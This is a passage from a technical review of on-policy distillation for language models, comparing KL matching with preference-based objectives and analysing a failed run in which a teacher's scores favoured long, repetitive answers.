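The training loss converged normally in both runs. To measure how strongly each student had adopted its teacher's preferences, the researchers ranked a fixed set of the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average correction, then tracked how much more probable the top tenth became relative to the bottom tenth. This gap in log-probability grew to 0.07 in the successful run and about 26 in the failed one, where the student wrote endless, repetitive answers. By this measure, the failed student had adopted its teacher's preferences far more strongly.

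The fault was in the preferences. Even before training, the answers that the second teacher scored highest were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. Yet the teacher's own answers showed no severe repetition, and only 2.1 per cent hit the length limit. This teacher could write good answers but gave high scores to bad ones, unlike the model from the network-route experiment described earlier, which could judge answers it could not write. The teacher probably scored repetitive answers highly because they are easy to predict. Once a passage has started to repeat, both models give the next token a probability near one, so the correction is close to zero. The average correction is otherwise negative, so a score near zero ranks high.

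With the same teacher, excluding answers that hit the length limit from the loss raised average accuracy on four tests from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent. Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning raised it to 16.4 per cent. The teacher's preferences therefore helped on some of the student's text and did harm on the rest.

The successful run made the student much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve. They gave the untrained student up to 1,024 attempts at the disputed problems and checked the solutions by hand.

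### Targets other than the teacher

If the teacher's preferences are imperfect, the best student should differ from the teacher. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the teacher as the reference model. The best policy under this objective is the teacher's distribution, tilted towards answers with high reward. Suppose the teacher gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 1. The best student gives the better answer a probability of 0.73, at a reverse KL of 0.11 from the teacher. Its average reward is therefore 0.73, compared with 0.5 for a perfect copy of the teacher, which has a divergence of zero.

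In their experiments, the teacher and student are the same model, except that the teacher is also given a worked solution to the problem. The reward r is not observed, so the method treats the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. The resulting loss is nearly the same as DPKD's. The researchers compared the method with OPSD, which matches the teacher's probabilities through a KL loss.

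| Student | Test | Before | KL matching | Preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 61.5 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 60.9 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 37.3 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 61.3 | 65.6 | 72.0 |

On AIME 2025, the student with KL matching peaked early and then declined, while the student without it kept improving. The decline is more informative than a comparison of final scores because it shows that continued training towards the teacher's probabilities can make the same student worse. The advantage in mathematics is small, though, at about one point or less. Also, if the teacher's and student's answers are both correct, the assumption that the teacher's is always better has little connection to the unknown reward.

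### Where closer matching did help

The strongest evidence that a student closer to its teacher can also be a better student comes from *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026). In an artificial task that required a skill, the share of exactly correct answers rose from near zero to above 95 per cent in all four models, while the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher fell towards zero. In a task that required facts the students had not learned, accuracy never exceeded about 30 per cent, and the divergence levelled off above zero. The remaining divergence was concentrated at the digits that depended on a missing fact, where the teacher assigned high probability to the correct digit and the student was guessing.

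Matching the teacher helps more in these tasks than in the earlier examples. The teacher assigns high probability to the correct answer, so matching it is almost the same as being right. In the skill task, the student can also learn to carry out every step, so it doesn't get stuck partway. Plain distillation probably worked so well in Xu and colleagues' experiments for similar reasons, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 3.3 to 42.7 per cent, most of the way to its teacher's. Among the DPKD variants that Li and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest divergence from the teacher also had the highest ROUGE-L score.

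Some of the apparent harm from matching may also come from how researchers sample the answers. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), students trained with reverse KL became slightly more accurate than the original student, while those trained with forward KL became less accurate and gave more random outputs. When the researchers sampled at a lower temperature, which reduces randomness, all twelve trained students beat the original on the mathematics test MATH500 (43.0 to 46.3 per cent, against 42.9). The students trained with forward KL had apparently learned something useful that the first test did not show.

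The TVKD experiments are further from these favourable conditions. MT-Bench questions are mostly open-ended, so many different answers can be good, and a much smaller student may not be able to finish every answer the teacher would begin. The teacher's own answers were far from perfect, so a closer copy would also reproduce many mistakes. The teacher is still well ahead of the students, so moving towards it could help, but that would have to be checked separately using the student's score.
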